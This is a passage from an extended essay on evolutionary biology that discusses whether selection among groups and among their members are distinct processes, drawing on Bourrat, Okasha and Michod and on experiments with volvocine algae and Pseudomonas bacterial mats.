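Bourrat first argued for a single process by looking at time. The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba had proposed a test for genuine selection among species: it should be able to oppose selection among organisms. Okasha thought that sexual reproduction passed this test. An asexual female produces only daughters, all of whom can have young, while a sexual female spends half her effort on sons. Asexual organisms should therefore spread faster, but sexual species adapt faster when conditions change and so should last longer.

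Bourrat (2015), in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Biologists usually measure an organism's fitness over one generation and a species' fitness over the time that species take to split or go extinct, which can be millions of years. He expects that if both were measured over the same period, asexual organisms and species would do better over a short, stable period, and sexual ones would do better over a long, changeable one. There would then be one process that changes direction over time, with no second process opposing it. He admits that nobody can measure a species' fitness over one generation of its organisms, or an organism's fitness over millions of years, so the prediction rests on reasoning alone.

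His remedy does work for Wade's small-number treatment. If counting stops at the census, a population with few adults has low fitness. But Wade then gave those populations more successors. If every new population starts with the same number of founders, a population with three successors contributes three times as many members to the next round as a population with one. Counting members over a full cycle, including Wade's selection, therefore agrees with counting groups.

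I would not conclude that sex persists because of a single cause just because the two kinds of selection act in the same direction.

According to Bourrat, sexual organisms have more descendants in the distant future because whole asexual lineages die out when conditions change. Those extinctions belong in the explanation whichever way a biologist counts fitness.

The biologist Matthew Herron looked for a counterexample to the 2015 argument in a blog post, *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2*. He expected to easily find a gene variant that becomes more common among colonies of cells while becoming rarer among the cells themselves over the same period, or at least one that changes at different rates in the two. His first candidate was a mutation that halves the number of cells in a colony. If each cell founds one daughter colony, an eight-celled colony leaves eight daughters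 with 64 cells in all, or eight per parent cell. A four-celled colony leaves four daughters with sixteen cells in all, or four per parent cell. The number of daughters per colony and the number of cells per parent cell both fall by half. The same happened with a mutation that stops half of a colony's cells from reproducing. Herron was left unsure whether Bourrat was right, though the paper had weakened his belief that the two counts sometimes give different results.

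His attempts failed because every colony in them has daughters of its own size. The counts can disagree in the generation when a mutation first changes the size of the daughters. Suppose that half of the colonies in an eight-celled population carry a mutation that makes their daughters four-celled. Each mutant founds eight daughters, as many as an ordinary colony, but these contain 32 cells instead of 64. The mutants' offspring therefore make up half of the new colonies but only a third of the new cells. This meets Herron's looser standard, but only for one generation, since the mutants' size is constant from then on. Bourrat's two lineages meet the stricter standard for eight generations because their groups change size every generation. Measuring both levels over the same period is therefore not enough to make the counts agree. Group size must also become stable, or the period must be long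 enough for the limits on group size to matter.

How long that takes depends on the range of possible sizes. B's groups ran out of members in nine generations because they started with 36. A species might start with a billion members. If each round of splitting tripled the number of species and doubled the total number of members, the average species would fall below one member after 52 rounds. At one round every million years, the two counts could disagree for about 50 million years.

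Bourrat accepts that species may be the exception to his argument. A species needs some members to exist, but no particular number, so the two counts could in fact differ. He suggests that the counts might still agree in the long run, because species with few members probably go extinct more often and split less. He leaves this open, and only data on living and fossil species could settle it.

A purely long-run count leaves out the spread of cancer within a patient. Tumour cells usually die with the patient and contribute nothing to distant generations, so Gardner gives them no reproductive value and does not regard their spread through the body as selection in the strict sense. He makes an exception for a cancer that can outlive its host, such as the facial tumour that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting, and treats it as a separate parasite. This is consistent with his definition, but faster-dividing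 cells do replace slower ones inside a patient, and a doctor who wants to know why needs to count cells over months.

Bourrat wrote in 2015 that no period is the best one for measuring fitness, because no single set of conditions is an organism's true environment. In 2023 he added that fitness calculated at the end of a long history can mislead about its beginning, since a variant that eventually wins might have lost to the competitors of an earlier stage. He would therefore divide the history into stages and measure fitness separately in each. This makes his position more useful but weakens the appeal to the long run, because the two counts can disagree within a short stage if group sizes are still changing. A researcher then has to say which count answers the question.

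Bourrat has also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about which level of selection is more fundamental. In *Levels of selection are artefacts of different fitness temporal measures* (2015), he called group selection a by-product of selection among individuals. In his 2023 paper, neither approach is superior, and the choice between them is practical.

Okasha may have changed his view too. Bourrat reads his more recent writing as suggesting that no single measure of fitness suits every situation, and that biologists can use whichever fits their model without worrying about what is ultimately real. This would bring Okasha close to Waters and conflict with his 2011 reply. But the evidence is thin. Bourrat says only that Okasha "might" have taken this path, and the article he cites, a 2022 reply by Autzen and Okasha to Takacs and Bourrat, is about the geometric mean as a measure of fitness.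 Someone can hold a view about how to average offspring numbers without holding any particular view about levels of selection. Bourrat rejects the idea that biologists can choose freely between measures in any case, because he thinks it would make it hopelessly difficult to explain how new levels of organisation arise.

Bourrat sees no harm, for most practical purposes, in talking as if there were two processes, especially once groups can assign their members to different tasks. When slime mould cells gather to reproduce, the same cell could become a spore or part of the stalk that holds the spores up. A forecast based on how fast the cell divided when it lived alone would be misleading, so a biologist does better to count whole slime moulds. Bourrat objects only when someone uses the distinction to explain how such groups arose, because on his reading the stages of a transition differ in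 how hard it is to keep track of the members, not in which process is at work.

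## Volvocine algae: from counting cells to counting colonies

A slime mould forms when separate cells gather, whereas animals and plants grow from a single cell whose descendants stay together. Biologists often use the volvocine algae, freshwater green algae that range from single cells to spheres of tens of thousands of cells, to study how this kind of growth began. In his 2006 book, Okasha built on the biologist Richard Michod's work to argue that selection changes from the first kind to the second as a group of cells becomes an individual. Biologists can use the algae to check whether the two fitness counts diverge during that change.

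### A series of living species

*Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* lives as a single cell and swims with two whip-like flagella. To reproduce asexually, it stops swimming, divides two to five times inside its own wall and releases up to 32 new cells. *Gonium pectorale* often has eight cells arranged in a plate. Each cell grows to about eight times its original size and then divides three times, and its eight daughter cells stay together as a new colony. A colony of eight therefore leaves eight daughter colonies.

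*Volvox carteri* forms a sphere with two types of cell. Many small body cells keep the colony swimming and never reproduce, while a few much larger reproductive cells each grow into a daughter colony inside the parent. A mutation in a single gene, *regA*, undoes this division of labour by turning body cells into reproductive cells that found colonies of their own.

These species are all alive today, so they are not successive steps in one history. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, notes that *V. carteri* did not descend from *C. reinhardtii*, just as humans did not descend from chimpanzees. Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019), in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, call living single-celled relatives a poor approximation of the ancestors, because they have kept evolving as single cells since the lineages split. Volvocine traits did not evolve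 in a steady progression either. Herron and Michod (2008) reconstructed their history and found that some had arisen more than once and others had reversed.

### The three stages

Michod argued that two things must happen before a group of cells becomes an individual. First, something must limit conflict among the cells, such as a life cycle in which each group starts from one cell, so that its members are nearly identical. Then the cells must divide the work of surviving and reproducing. Until they do, he argued, the group's fitness is a cross-level by-product that only reflects the fitness of its cells. Okasha divided the process into three stages by how a group's fitness relates to the average fitness of its cells.

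In the first stage, cells cooperate in loose groups, and a group's fitness is defined as the average fitness of its cells. If the cells in a cooperative group average three offspring each and those in a less cooperative group average two, the groups' fitnesses are 3 and 2. There are no offspring groups to count if the offspring scatter, so only the first kind of selection applies in that case.

In the second stage, groups produce new groups, and a group's fitness is the number it produces, but this number is still proportional to the success of its cells. Suppose every colony starts from one cell, colonies of one type grow to 32 cells and those of another to 16, and one cell in eight leaves to start a new colony. Each larger colony then produces four daughter colonies and each smaller one produces two. Okasha calls this stage a grey area because it could be described as either kind of selection.

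In the third stage, the proportion no longer holds. Michod defined a cell's fitness as its viability (ability to survive) multiplied by its fecundity (ability to reproduce), and a colony's fitness as the colony's own viability multiplied by its own fecundity. Suppose a cell that splits its effort between the two tasks reaches only 0.4 of the maximum in each, while a specialist reaches 1 in one task and 0 in the other. If a colony's viability and fecundity are the averages of its cells', two-celled colonies compare as follows.

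| | Two unspecialised cells | One body cell and one reproductive cell |
|---|---|---|
| Viability of each cell | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| Fecundity of each cell | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 1 |
| Average cell fitness | 0.16 | 0 |
| Colony fitness | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Specialisation raises the colony's fitness by more than half and lowers its cells' average fitness to zero. On this account, one can no longer calculate the colony's fitness from that average, so selection among colonies must be of the second kind.

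Michod's models also include a mechanism that could carry groups through this sequence. Each group grows from one cell, and mutations turn some cooperating cells into defectors, which divide faster but reduce the number of offspring the group can produce. A second gene can set aside a line of reproductive cells early on. This line divides fewer times, so defectors have less opportunity to arise and take over. Once the gene has spread, cooperators can be far more common, selection within groups is weaker, and offspring groups resemble their parents more closely. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod describes these models as heuristic devices and says they are not specific to the volvocine algae.

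### Do body cells have zero fitness?

Bourrat objects that the zeros in the third stage cannot describe the cells themselves. A reproductive cell with no viability would be dead, and a dead cell can't found a colony. The cell invests nothing in the colony's survival, but that is different from being unable to survive itself. A zero for reproduction doesn't fit body cells either, since they descend from cells that divided many times as the colony grew.

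He also argues that body cells reproduce in a broad sense. A colony with too few of them sinks, and one with too many wastes cells that could have founded new colonies, so adding or removing one body cell changes how many cells the next generation has. This is enough for what Godfrey-Smith calls formal reproduction, in which parents influence the form of their offspring without passing on their own material. Some viruses reproduce this way, since they copy their genes into a different molecule and back.

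The average in the third stage is above zero even if cells are credited only with their direct descendants. Suppose a *Volvox*-like colony has 2,000 body cells and 16 reproductive cells, and each reproductive cell founds a colony of the same size. Each reproductive cell then has 2,016 descendants in the next generation of colonies and each body cell has none, so the average is 16 per cell. The colony also leaves 16 daughter colonies. Sterile cells therefore don't make the two counts differ, as long as colonies stay the same size and the counts cover a whole colony generation.

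The counts can differ over shorter periods. Bourrat imagines two types of organism that take the same time to reproduce. Cells of type A leave an average of 2 offspring per cell generation and those of type B about 1.43, because B produces a sterile body cell earlier. The extra body cell supports more rounds of cell division, so B ends up with four offspring organisms and A with three. A biologist who counts cells after each division would wrongly conclude that A is fitter. If the biologist follows the founding cells' descendants until the next generation of organisms, the cells' fitness is 3 for A and 4 for B, the same as the organisms'.

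Bourrat concludes that a transition separates the generations of cells and colonies but not their fitness. On this view, counting colonies gives better predictions only because conditions change over a colony's life and cells affect one another in too many ways for anyone to track their success.

Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reply that Bourrat and Godfrey-Smith misread the model. The zero was meant to be the fitness a specialised cell would have if it lived alone, which they call its counterfactual fitness. They concede that Michod's 2005 paper contributed to the confusion by presenting the zero as the cells' actual fitness. Bourrat had already considered the counterfactual reading and thought it could not show that the levels are distinct, because a person who would have died without their mother's milk does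 not for that reason have zero fitness.

Shelton and Michod's clarification makes the fitness of zero defensible but weakens the third stage. A *Volvox* body cell that could leave no offspring on its own certainly depends on its colony, but that doesn't settle whether the colony's output of offspring colonies can be expressed in cells, which is what Okasha's claim of independence was about.

### What "group" and "individual" selection mean here

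Shelton and Michod find two meanings each for "group selection" and "individual selection". Group selection can mean that groups differ in fitness, or that living in a group changes its members' fitness. Individual selection can mean that members of the same group differ in fitness, or that selection would favour some types over others even if the groups had no effect. They call this second meaning global individual selection.

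The difference matters in small algal colonies that grow from one cell, because all the cells are nearly identical. Contextual analysis, which compares the effect of a member's trait with that of its group's average, fails here because the two are always the same. Price's equation attributes all the change to selection between groups. Shelton and Michod instead divide the change by comparing each cell's fitness in its colony with its counterfactual fitness:

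change in average trait = Cov(w − Ω, z) + Cov(Ω, z)

Here z is the trait, w is a cell's fitness in its colony, and Ω is its counterfactual fitness, with both fitnesses divided by the population's average actual fitness. The first term measures the effect of living in the group, and the second is global individual selection.

Their model concerns how much a cell invests in growth. Fast growth raises a cell's output but also its risk of dying, and cells in larger colonies die less often. Suppose half the colonies consist of fast growers (z = 1) and half of slow growers (z = 0), with these numbers of offspring per cell:

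| | Fast growers | Slow growers |
|---|---|---|
| In their colony | 6 | 4 |
| Alone | 2 | 4 |

The share of fast growers rises from 50 to 60 percent. The group term is +0.2 and the individual term is −0.1, so the advantage of fast growth in colonies outweighs the disadvantage that fast growers would have as single cells. Price's equation would give only a between-group term of 0.1, which would not show that the two effects oppose each other.

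In the full model, cells become better suited to colony life and worse suited to living alone, while the fitness of a colony and the fitness of its cells stay equal. A transition can therefore progress far without the two counts differing. Counterfactual fitness would track its progress better, but only if selection among groups is the only reason cells become worse at living alone. Chance mutations in genes that colonial cells no longer need could also make them worse at it, and Shelton and Michod deliberately leave such complications out.

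Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, also keep the first count throughout. They start from a known mathematical identity between selection and Bayes' rule. Under selection, a type's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Bayes' rule has the same form, with a hypothesis's probability in place of the share and the probability of the data under that hypothesis in place of fitness. For example, two types with equal shares and fitnesses of 3 and 2 move to shares of 60 and 40 percent. Two equally likely hypotheses would move to probabilities of 60 and 40 percent if one made the observed data 1.5 times as probable as the other.

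Czégel and colleagues extend this identity to members nested in groups. A group's fitness is always the average of its members' fitness, although a member's fitness may depend on its group. A new level arises when the units that join it do better on average than they did before, which corresponds to choosing a more complex statistical model because it explains the data better. Lower-level units "freeze" when their fitness depends only on which group they belong to. The definition of a group's fitness never changes in this model, so the model gives no reason to expect selection of the first kind to come before the second. But it assumes that groups are available to join, and it does not cover how a group's identity evolves.

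### Explaining the first groups

Selection among groups requires groups that already meet Lewontin's three conditions. A transition is supposed to produce such groups, so selection among groups can hardly explain where the first ones came from. Clarke calls this a "chicken and egg problem" for accounts of transitions, although she thinks it can be solved.

She describes a transition as a population's change from a state where heritable differences in fitness exist only among free-living units, such as cells, to one where they exist only among groups of those units. She argues that selection cannot cause the first step away from the starting state. Most researchers, she says, have asked what stops selfish members from destroying groups, and have taken for granted how groups form and what advantage they offer. Those details matter because the way cells first come together may leave them no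 opportunity to cheat.

The algae suggest how the first multicellular groups could have arisen. A dividing *Chlamydomonas* already holds its daughter cells together for a short time. Shelton and Michod point out that if the daughters stuck together for longer, the cell's life cycle would become that of a group founded by one cell. Conflict within the group would be low from the start, without any adaptation to prevent it. A mutation in a single cell could therefore produce the first group, and selection could act on groups afterwards.

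### Chlamydomonas under attack

Herron and colleagues tested whether a predator could drive this change. Many predators can swallow prey only up to a certain size, so clumps of algae may survive where single cells do not. The researchers kept five genetically mixed populations of *C. reinhardtii* with *Paramecium tetraurelia*, a single-celled predator that filters its food from the water, and kept controls without it. After 50 weekly transfers, or about 750 generations, two of the five populations had evolved multicellular forms and none of the controls had. Boyd, Rosenzweig and Herron (2018) note in *Analysis of motility in multicellular Chlamydomonas reinhardtii evolved under predation* that the species never had a multicellular ancestor, so the algae were not recovering a lost ability.

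The researchers studied nine strains in detail, seven from the two populations that had changed and two from a control population. They measured the clusters over six days of growth and filmed the strains for 72 hours to see what the clusters released.

| Strains | Median cells per cluster at largest | What they released |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the control population | 1 | Single cells |
| Two from predator populations that kept the ancestral life cycle | 1.4 and 1.8 | Single cells |
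| One whose daughters sometimes stay in the parent's matrix | 1.8 | Mostly single cells |
| One whose clusters also trap free-swimming cells | 4.0 | Mostly single cells |
| Three whose cells stay inside the parent's wall | 5.6, 5.6 and 6.2 | Often groups, of up to 64 cells |

Most of the evolved strains remained multicellular through four years in the laboratory without predators, so the change was heritable. To see whether clusters offered protection, the team exposed twelve multicellular and twelve single-celled strains to a different predator, the rotifer, a microscopic animal. After almost five days, the rotifers had reduced the density of the single-celled cultures about 2.5 times as much as that of the multicellular ones. Losses varied widely among the multicellular strains, with a standard deviation nearly twice the average, so some were probably much better protected than others.

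The experiment supports the proposed answer to Clarke's problem, because clusters appeared in a population of single cells within about a year and an ordinary predator gave them an advantage. However, the change did not occur in three of the five populations, and an earlier experiment that selected *C. reinhardtii* for fast sinking produced multicellular forms in only one of ten. Ordinary *C. reinhardtii* can also form temporary clumps when predators are present, so the starting populations probably had some of the machinery needed to form clusters.

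The experiment supports Okasha's sequence less well. In three strains, clusters formed from one cell's descendants and released new clusters, so biologists could have counted offspring groups as soon as these forms existed. In the strain that trapped passing cells, clusters had no single parent and mostly released single cells, so only the first count suits it. Both types arose from the same ancestral species under the same predator, and neither was clearly an earlier version of the other. However, the researchers isolated strains only at the end, so they could not have seen every step.

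### How well the stages fit the algae

*Gonium* shows how hard it is to assign even a living species to a stage. In an eight-celled colony, each cell produces eight cells and the colony produces eight colonies, so colony fitness equals average cell fitness, as in the first stage. But colonies also produce new colonies, as in the second. The equality assumes that all cells in a colony survive and reproduce alike and that generations are equally long, and biologists have few data on deaths inside colonies. If groups began when daughter cells failed to separate, the volvocine algae may never have had a stage of loose, non-reproducing groups.

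In his later review, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, Okasha allows that intermediate forms with moderate cooperation may be stable in their own right, and warns against assuming that they tend to lead to a new individual. He also thinks that general principles explain transitions only coarsely, so understanding any one transition requires knowing the actual sequence of steps. That is a good reason not to treat his own three stages as a record of what happened.

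The observations support the contrast between the ends of the series, since a *Chlamydomonas* cell can complete its life alone while a *Volvox* body cell leaves no colonies of its own. The order in between is mostly a scheme for asking which count is useful. Researchers could test that order directly with Herron's strains by counting the cells and clusters that each cluster leaves, then separating some of its cells and measuring how well they reproduce alone. Repeating this every hundred generations would show whether the counts diverge as cells become dependent on their group or stay equal, as in Shelton and Michod's model.

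## Bacterial mats: how groups begin to reproduce

Some of the evolved algae could release new clusters as soon as they began forming clusters. Many other groups form without the ability to produce new groups, so they have no offspring to count until they acquire it. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* forms such groups in a vial of broth, and Paul Rainey and other biologists have used it to study how they could begin to reproduce.

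### Mats that collapse

In an unshaken vial, the bacteria soon use up the oxygen in the broth except at the surface. The ancestral "smooth" cells don't stick together. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders make too much cellulose, which glues cells together after they divide, so their descendants form a mat across the surface. Spiers (2014), in *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage*, reports that these mutants appear within days and grow faster than cells lower in the vial because they get more oxygen.

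Making glue slows a cell's growth, and a cell in the mat gets oxygen whether or not it makes any. New mutations that shut off the glue turn mat cells back into smooth cells, which spread through the mat without helping to hold it together until it collapses. Altruists can make up for their losses within a group if their groups grow more than others, but mats can do this only if they produce new mats.

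Biologists often call the smooth cells cheats, and on accounts like Michod's a group must control them before it can become an individual. In 2010 Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed that the cheats could instead be the groups' first means of reproduction. If a smooth cell leaves the mat and reaches an empty stretch of surface, and a mutation restores glue production, its descendants form a new mat. The smooth cell then serves as a propagule in the mat's two-stage life cycle. The mat cells resemble a body, which keeps the group near the oxygen and eventually dies, and the smooth cells resemble eggs or sperm.

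*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares the smooth cells in bacterial mats with cancers that pass from one animal to another. In both cases, a lineage of cells arises within a group and multiplies at the group's expense. The cancer remains a parasite, but the smooth cells become part of how the mats reproduce.

### Two ways of founding the next mat

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tested the proposal in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) by making mats reproduce through their smooth cells. Each generation began with one colony of mat-forming cells in a fresh vial. After six days the researchers checked that the mat was intact, spread a sample on a plate and collected every smooth colony that grew. They put these cells into another vial, where new mat-forming mutants had three days to appear. One colony of the most common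 mat-forming type then founded the next generation. A line died out if its mat collapsed early or produced no smooth cells, or if the smooth cells produced no mat-formers.

In a first trial with 120 lines, all were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced enough smooth cells by day six. The researchers then let successful lines multiply by dividing 120 lines into 15 sets of eight and replacing each failed line with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from its set. Each set needed about five replacements per generation. After ten generations, or 140 days, every set still had living lines, although in rare cases a whole set had died and the researchers had restarted it from another.

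In a parallel regime with the same numbers, the researchers removed the smooth cells. After six days they transferred mat-forming colonies instead, so a mat reproduced roughly as if a piece of it had broken off.

They took one mat-forming type from each set and let it compete with a marked strain through one full life cycle. A line's fitness was the share of the new mats that it founded, which is collective fitness 2. They also counted all the cells in its mats on day six, both smooth and mat-forming. Like Wade's count of beetles, this is closer to collective fitness 1, taken as a total. The table compares the evolved lines with their ancestors. The P values give the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no true difference.

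| | Smooth cells found the next stage | Mat-forming cells found the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new mats founded | Rose (P = 0.039) | Rose (P < 0.0001) |
| Cells in the mats on day six | Fell (P = 0.003) | Rose (P = 0.036) |
| Production of smooth cells by mats | Earlier and more reliable | Later and in fewer lines |

When the researchers purged smooth cells, lines did better because their cells did better, which Hammerschmidt and colleagues regard as a by-product of selection among cells. When the researchers used smooth cells, the evolved mats contained fewer cells but founded more mats, and their smooth cells did not grow significantly faster than before. The most successful lines were those that reliably produced smooth cells in time.

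The last row of the table is the best evidence that selection among lines caused the change. The two regimes differed only in which cells went on to the next stage, and the rate at which mats produced smooth cells changed in opposite directions under the two. The improvement in the number of mats founded is less certain in the smooth-cell regime, because its p-value is only just below 0.05 and it is based on 14 evolved types.

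### A switch in the genes

At first, a line had to wait for a new mutation at each stage. Hammerschmidt and colleagues sequenced the most successful line, number 17, and found that it had evolved a way to switch back and forth between the two forms by gaining and losing a single DNA letter. One of the genes that control the glue, *wspR*, contains a run of seven copies of the letter G. If a copying error adds an eighth, the cell can no longer read the gene correctly and stops making glue. If another error removes the extra letter, the glue returns. Line 17 also had a mutation in *mutS*, a gene for repairing copying errors, that made these errors far more common.

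When the researchers restored the normal *mutS* gene, the line switched much less reliably. The faulty version had arisen in one line and spread to all eight in its set. In a later trial with faster transfers, the two best ancestral lines completed two life cycles before they failed, while the two best evolved lines completed five and were still going when the trial ended.

The switch also improved heredity. Before it existed, a new mat could form through a mutation in any of dozens of genes, so it might differ a lot from its parent. With the switch, parent and offspring mats usually formed through the same gene. The mutation made cells copy their DNA less accurately, but it persisted because it helped a line found mats, and lines that switched on time replaced lines that did not.

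### What the cell count left out

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of the lines had become "decoupled" from the fitness of their cells, as in the last of Okasha's three stages. Three of the four authors have since rejected that conclusion. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), they call the comparison of line and cell fitness "spurious" because the measure for lines covered a full generation of mats and the measure for cells only part of one.

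They distinguish three ways to measure the fitness of cells. The first is to count cells inside an isolated group, as the 2014 experiment did. The second is to estimate how cells would grow if they could not form groups, which is Shelton and Michod's counterfactual fitness. The third is to count all the cells in all the groups while groups grow, die and release new ones. Only the third covers the same events as a count of groups.

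A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose groups have either one cell or two. In each time step, half of the single-celled groups grow to two cells and the rest stay as they are, while every two-celled group survives and releases three single cells. If there are 200 small groups and 100 large ones, there are 300 groups and 400 cells. One step later there are 400 small groups and 200 large ones, which makes 600 groups and 800 cells. Both totals have doubled, and they will keep doubling because the ratio of small to large groups has not changed. But a biologist who isolated single-celled groups and counted the cells inside them would find that the number of cells grew only 1.5 times per step. Cells that could not form groups would not multiply, since single cells release nothing.

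For any number of sizes, let c(t) be the list of how many groups there are of each size, and let A be the table of rates at which groups of one size give rise to groups of another. Then

c(t + 1) = A c(t)

Once the mix of sizes is stable, every entry in the list grows by the same factor λ, the largest eigenvalue of A (2 in the example). The number of cells is a weighted sum of these entries, so it also grows by λ. Bourrat and colleagues use this to prove that cells and groups have the same long-run growth rate, ln λ. The proof requires a stable mix of sizes, a condition that Bourrat's two imaginary lineages did not meet.

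The same correction applies to the mats. On day six the researchers counted every cell in a mat, but in the smooth-cell regime they discarded all the mat-forming cells. Each new mat started from one colony, so counting founding colonies over the whole nine days would have given exactly the number of new mats. The data show a conflict between two traits, since mats that produced smooth cells on time contained fewer cells overall. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (Bourrat 2023) adds that the experiment seemed to support Okasha's view that the two kinds of selection are separate processes, but that fitnesses from different environments cannot support it. The rise in the number of mats founded is still valid because it does not depend on this comparison.

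### Patches, dispersal and slow growth

The researchers gave the mats separate places to live and a regular time for moving between them, both of which the mats had lacked. An outside structure like this, which makes groups reproduce before they can do so themselves, is called an ecological scaffold. *Individuality Through Ecology* describes a simple case that needs no glue or cooperation among cells. Food lies in separate patches. Cells settle in a patch, grow until the food is gone, and then begin to die. From time to time, wind or water carries some survivors to new patches.

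The outcome depends on how long the cells must wait. Suppose a single cell founds each patch, and each patch has enough food for 1,024 cells. Fast cells divide every hour and slow cells every two hours. Once the food is gone, the population halves every five hours.

| Time of dispersal | Cells alive in a fast patch | Cells alive in a slow patch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 256 | 16 |
| 30 hours | 64 | 256 |

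If every living cell has the same chance of starting a new patch, fast cells start 94 percent of the next patches when dispersal comes after eight hours, but slow cells start 80 percent when it comes after thirty, because their patches last longer. By then, the fast cells have been dying for twenty hours, having run out of food after ten, whereas the slow cells took twenty hours to use up their food.

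This result depends on each patch starting from a single cell. If a fast cell and a slow cell shared a patch, the fast cell's descendants would outnumber the slow cell's by sixteen to one after eight hours, and they would eat food that the slow cells would need later. With single-cell founding, slow cells compete mostly with other patches rather than with faster neighbours. Each patch also has one parent patch, which it resembles, as in a propagule pool.

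The model's inventors simulated 64 patches through 200 rounds of dispersal, with mutations that changed how fast cells grew. The starting cells reached their peak number after about 16.5 units of time. With dispersal every 10 units, cells evolved to grow as fast as the model allowed. With dispersal every 30 units, they evolved to grow more slowly, and patches held more living cells at dispersal. Varying the time of dispersal from patch to patch slowed this change but did not prevent it.

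They then added cells that could not reproduce or disperse but helped other cells to do so. When dispersal was slow, these sterile cells rose to about 15 percent of births. When it was fast, they disappeared, because anything that slowed a patch's growth put it at too great a disadvantage. A division of labour between body cells and reproductive cells can therefore begin in a patch that can reproduce only by being carried.

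*On the evolutionary origins of host–microbe associations* describes a similar effect among microbes that live in animals. Fast microbes outcompete slow ones within each patch, but patches with more slow microbes decay later and allow more hosts to mature, so the hosts that leave carry more of the slow type.

Counting patches and counting cells give the same answer here, as long as the cells are counted at dispersal. A count of cells after eight hours favours the fast type, even if dispersal comes after thirty hours and favours the slow type. Bourrat and colleagues use the model to explain why groups can seem to gain fitness at their cells' expense. The cells grow less in the short term, but their descendants colonise more patches as a result.

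### Ten more generations of mats

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, took line 17 through ten more generations to see whether its switch still helped. They compared it with a version whose *mutS* they had repaired, and grew both in ordinary vials and in vials twice as wide, where a mat has to span a larger surface. Each of the four treatments had 48 lineages in blocks of eight, and a random survivor again replaced each lineage that failed.

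| Lineages | Vials | What happened | New mutations per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the switch | Ordinary | Few lineages died, but mats became less durable | 13.0 |
| With the switch | Wide | Many mats collapsed at first, fewer from the fifth generation | 12.2 |
| Without the switch | Ordinary | Many lineages died, with no clear improvement | 1.0 |
| Without the switch | Wide | Nearly all died, then one lineage replaced the rest | 29.0 |

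In wide vials, the lineages without a switch would all have died by the third generation if one had not acquired a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, during the second. Its descendants filled all 48 places by the end. When the researchers reversed this single-letter change in the DNA, the lineage lost most of its advantage, mainly because its smooth cells became worse at producing new mat-formers. So a switch based on faulty repair evolved twice, in different genes, when selection among lineages was strong.

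The result in the first row fits the theory, though it looks like a failure. Selection among groups requires some groups to die, or at least fail to reproduce. In ordinary vials, lineages with the switch rarely died, so better lineages had few empty places to fill. Selection among lineages therefore almost stopped, while selection among cells inside each mat continued and wore away traits that had helped mats last.

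Lineages without the switch in ordinary vials show how much chance can matter. In one block, seven of the eight lineages died in the fifth generation, and the survivor filled all eight vials in the sixth. It had eleven living descendants at the end. Measured by its offspring groups, it was very successful, but several surviving lineages in this treatment did no better than the ancestor when the researchers tested them. Doulcier and colleagues attribute the pattern almost entirely to luck. With only eight lineages in a block, one bad generation is enough to cause this kind of group-level drift.

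For this reason, they measured fitness by estimating how likely a lineage was to survive another life cycle, instead of counting its offspring lineages. All survivors had the same chance of being copied, and the number of copies depended on how many others had died. Estimating survival is a sensible way to measure collective fitness 2 when groups are few, because it reflects how many offspring a group can be expected to leave rather than how many it happened to leave.

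### When a group has more than one kind of member

All the cells of a new mat come from one colony, so the mat's heredity depends mainly on its genes. Heredity is harder to maintain in a community of several strains, because each new community also needs the right mixture. Suppose the best community is half red cells and half blue cells, and each new one starts from four cells chosen at random. On average, only three in eight will start with two of each. If both strains grow equally fast, the others will keep the wrong mixture, so many offspring communities will differ from their parents.

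In 2020 Doulcier, Lambert, De Monte and Rainey modelled selection on whole communities that start from such small samples. Interactions between the cells evolved until new communities returned to their parent's composition, even when chance had changed the mix of founding cells. In the example, this could happen if red cells grew faster whenever blue cells were common, and blue cells grew faster whenever red cells were common. Selection among communities then improves the heredity it depends on. Part of what such a community passes on is a set of interactions, as with Goodnight's pairs of beetle species.

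### Vials and reeds

The main objection is that the experimenters, not the mats, supplied the life cycle. They gave each mat six days, identified smooth cells by the look of their colonies, moved them to a fresh vial, and copied a survivor when a line failed. Unlike Wade, they did not rank the groups and reward the best. They chose at random among the survivors, but they defined what counted as surviving.

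Doulcier and colleagues reply with the example of reeds in a pond. Each reed gives a mat something to attach to, and the space between reeds keeps mats apart. When a mat fails and sinks, its reed becomes vacant. Cells from a surviving mat may drift there and found a new mat, which will probably resemble the one they came from. Mats that last longer and release more cells therefore leave more successors, without anyone choosing them.

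The reply shows that a natural setting could do the experimenter's job, but its reeds are a thought experiment, not a field study. In a pond, cells from several mats could land on one reed, mixing smooth cells and mat-formers from different parents in the new mat. This would reduce the differences between mats, as a migrant pool does. The smooth-cell regime left mat-forming cells behind, but no one would remove them in a pond, so a mat could also spread by breaking apart. The experiment found that reproducing this way favours changes that help individual cells. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* treats natural scaffolds and deliberately engineered ones as separate uses of the idea, and the vials are an engineered scaffold.

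In the model in *The role of the ecological scaffold*, a type that benefits its whole group can take over only if food is very scarce and groups also disperse. A sudden rise in food would let the selfish type return. *Stability of Ecologically Scaffolded Traits During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2023) models a scaffold that covers a whole population for a time and then disappears. Only group traits that arise from interactions between members can outlast it. A trait that each cell has by itself, such as slower growth, would be lost. The same models suggest that scaffolding works only in a limited zone of the environment, although groups that have acquired a lasting trait there can spread outside it.

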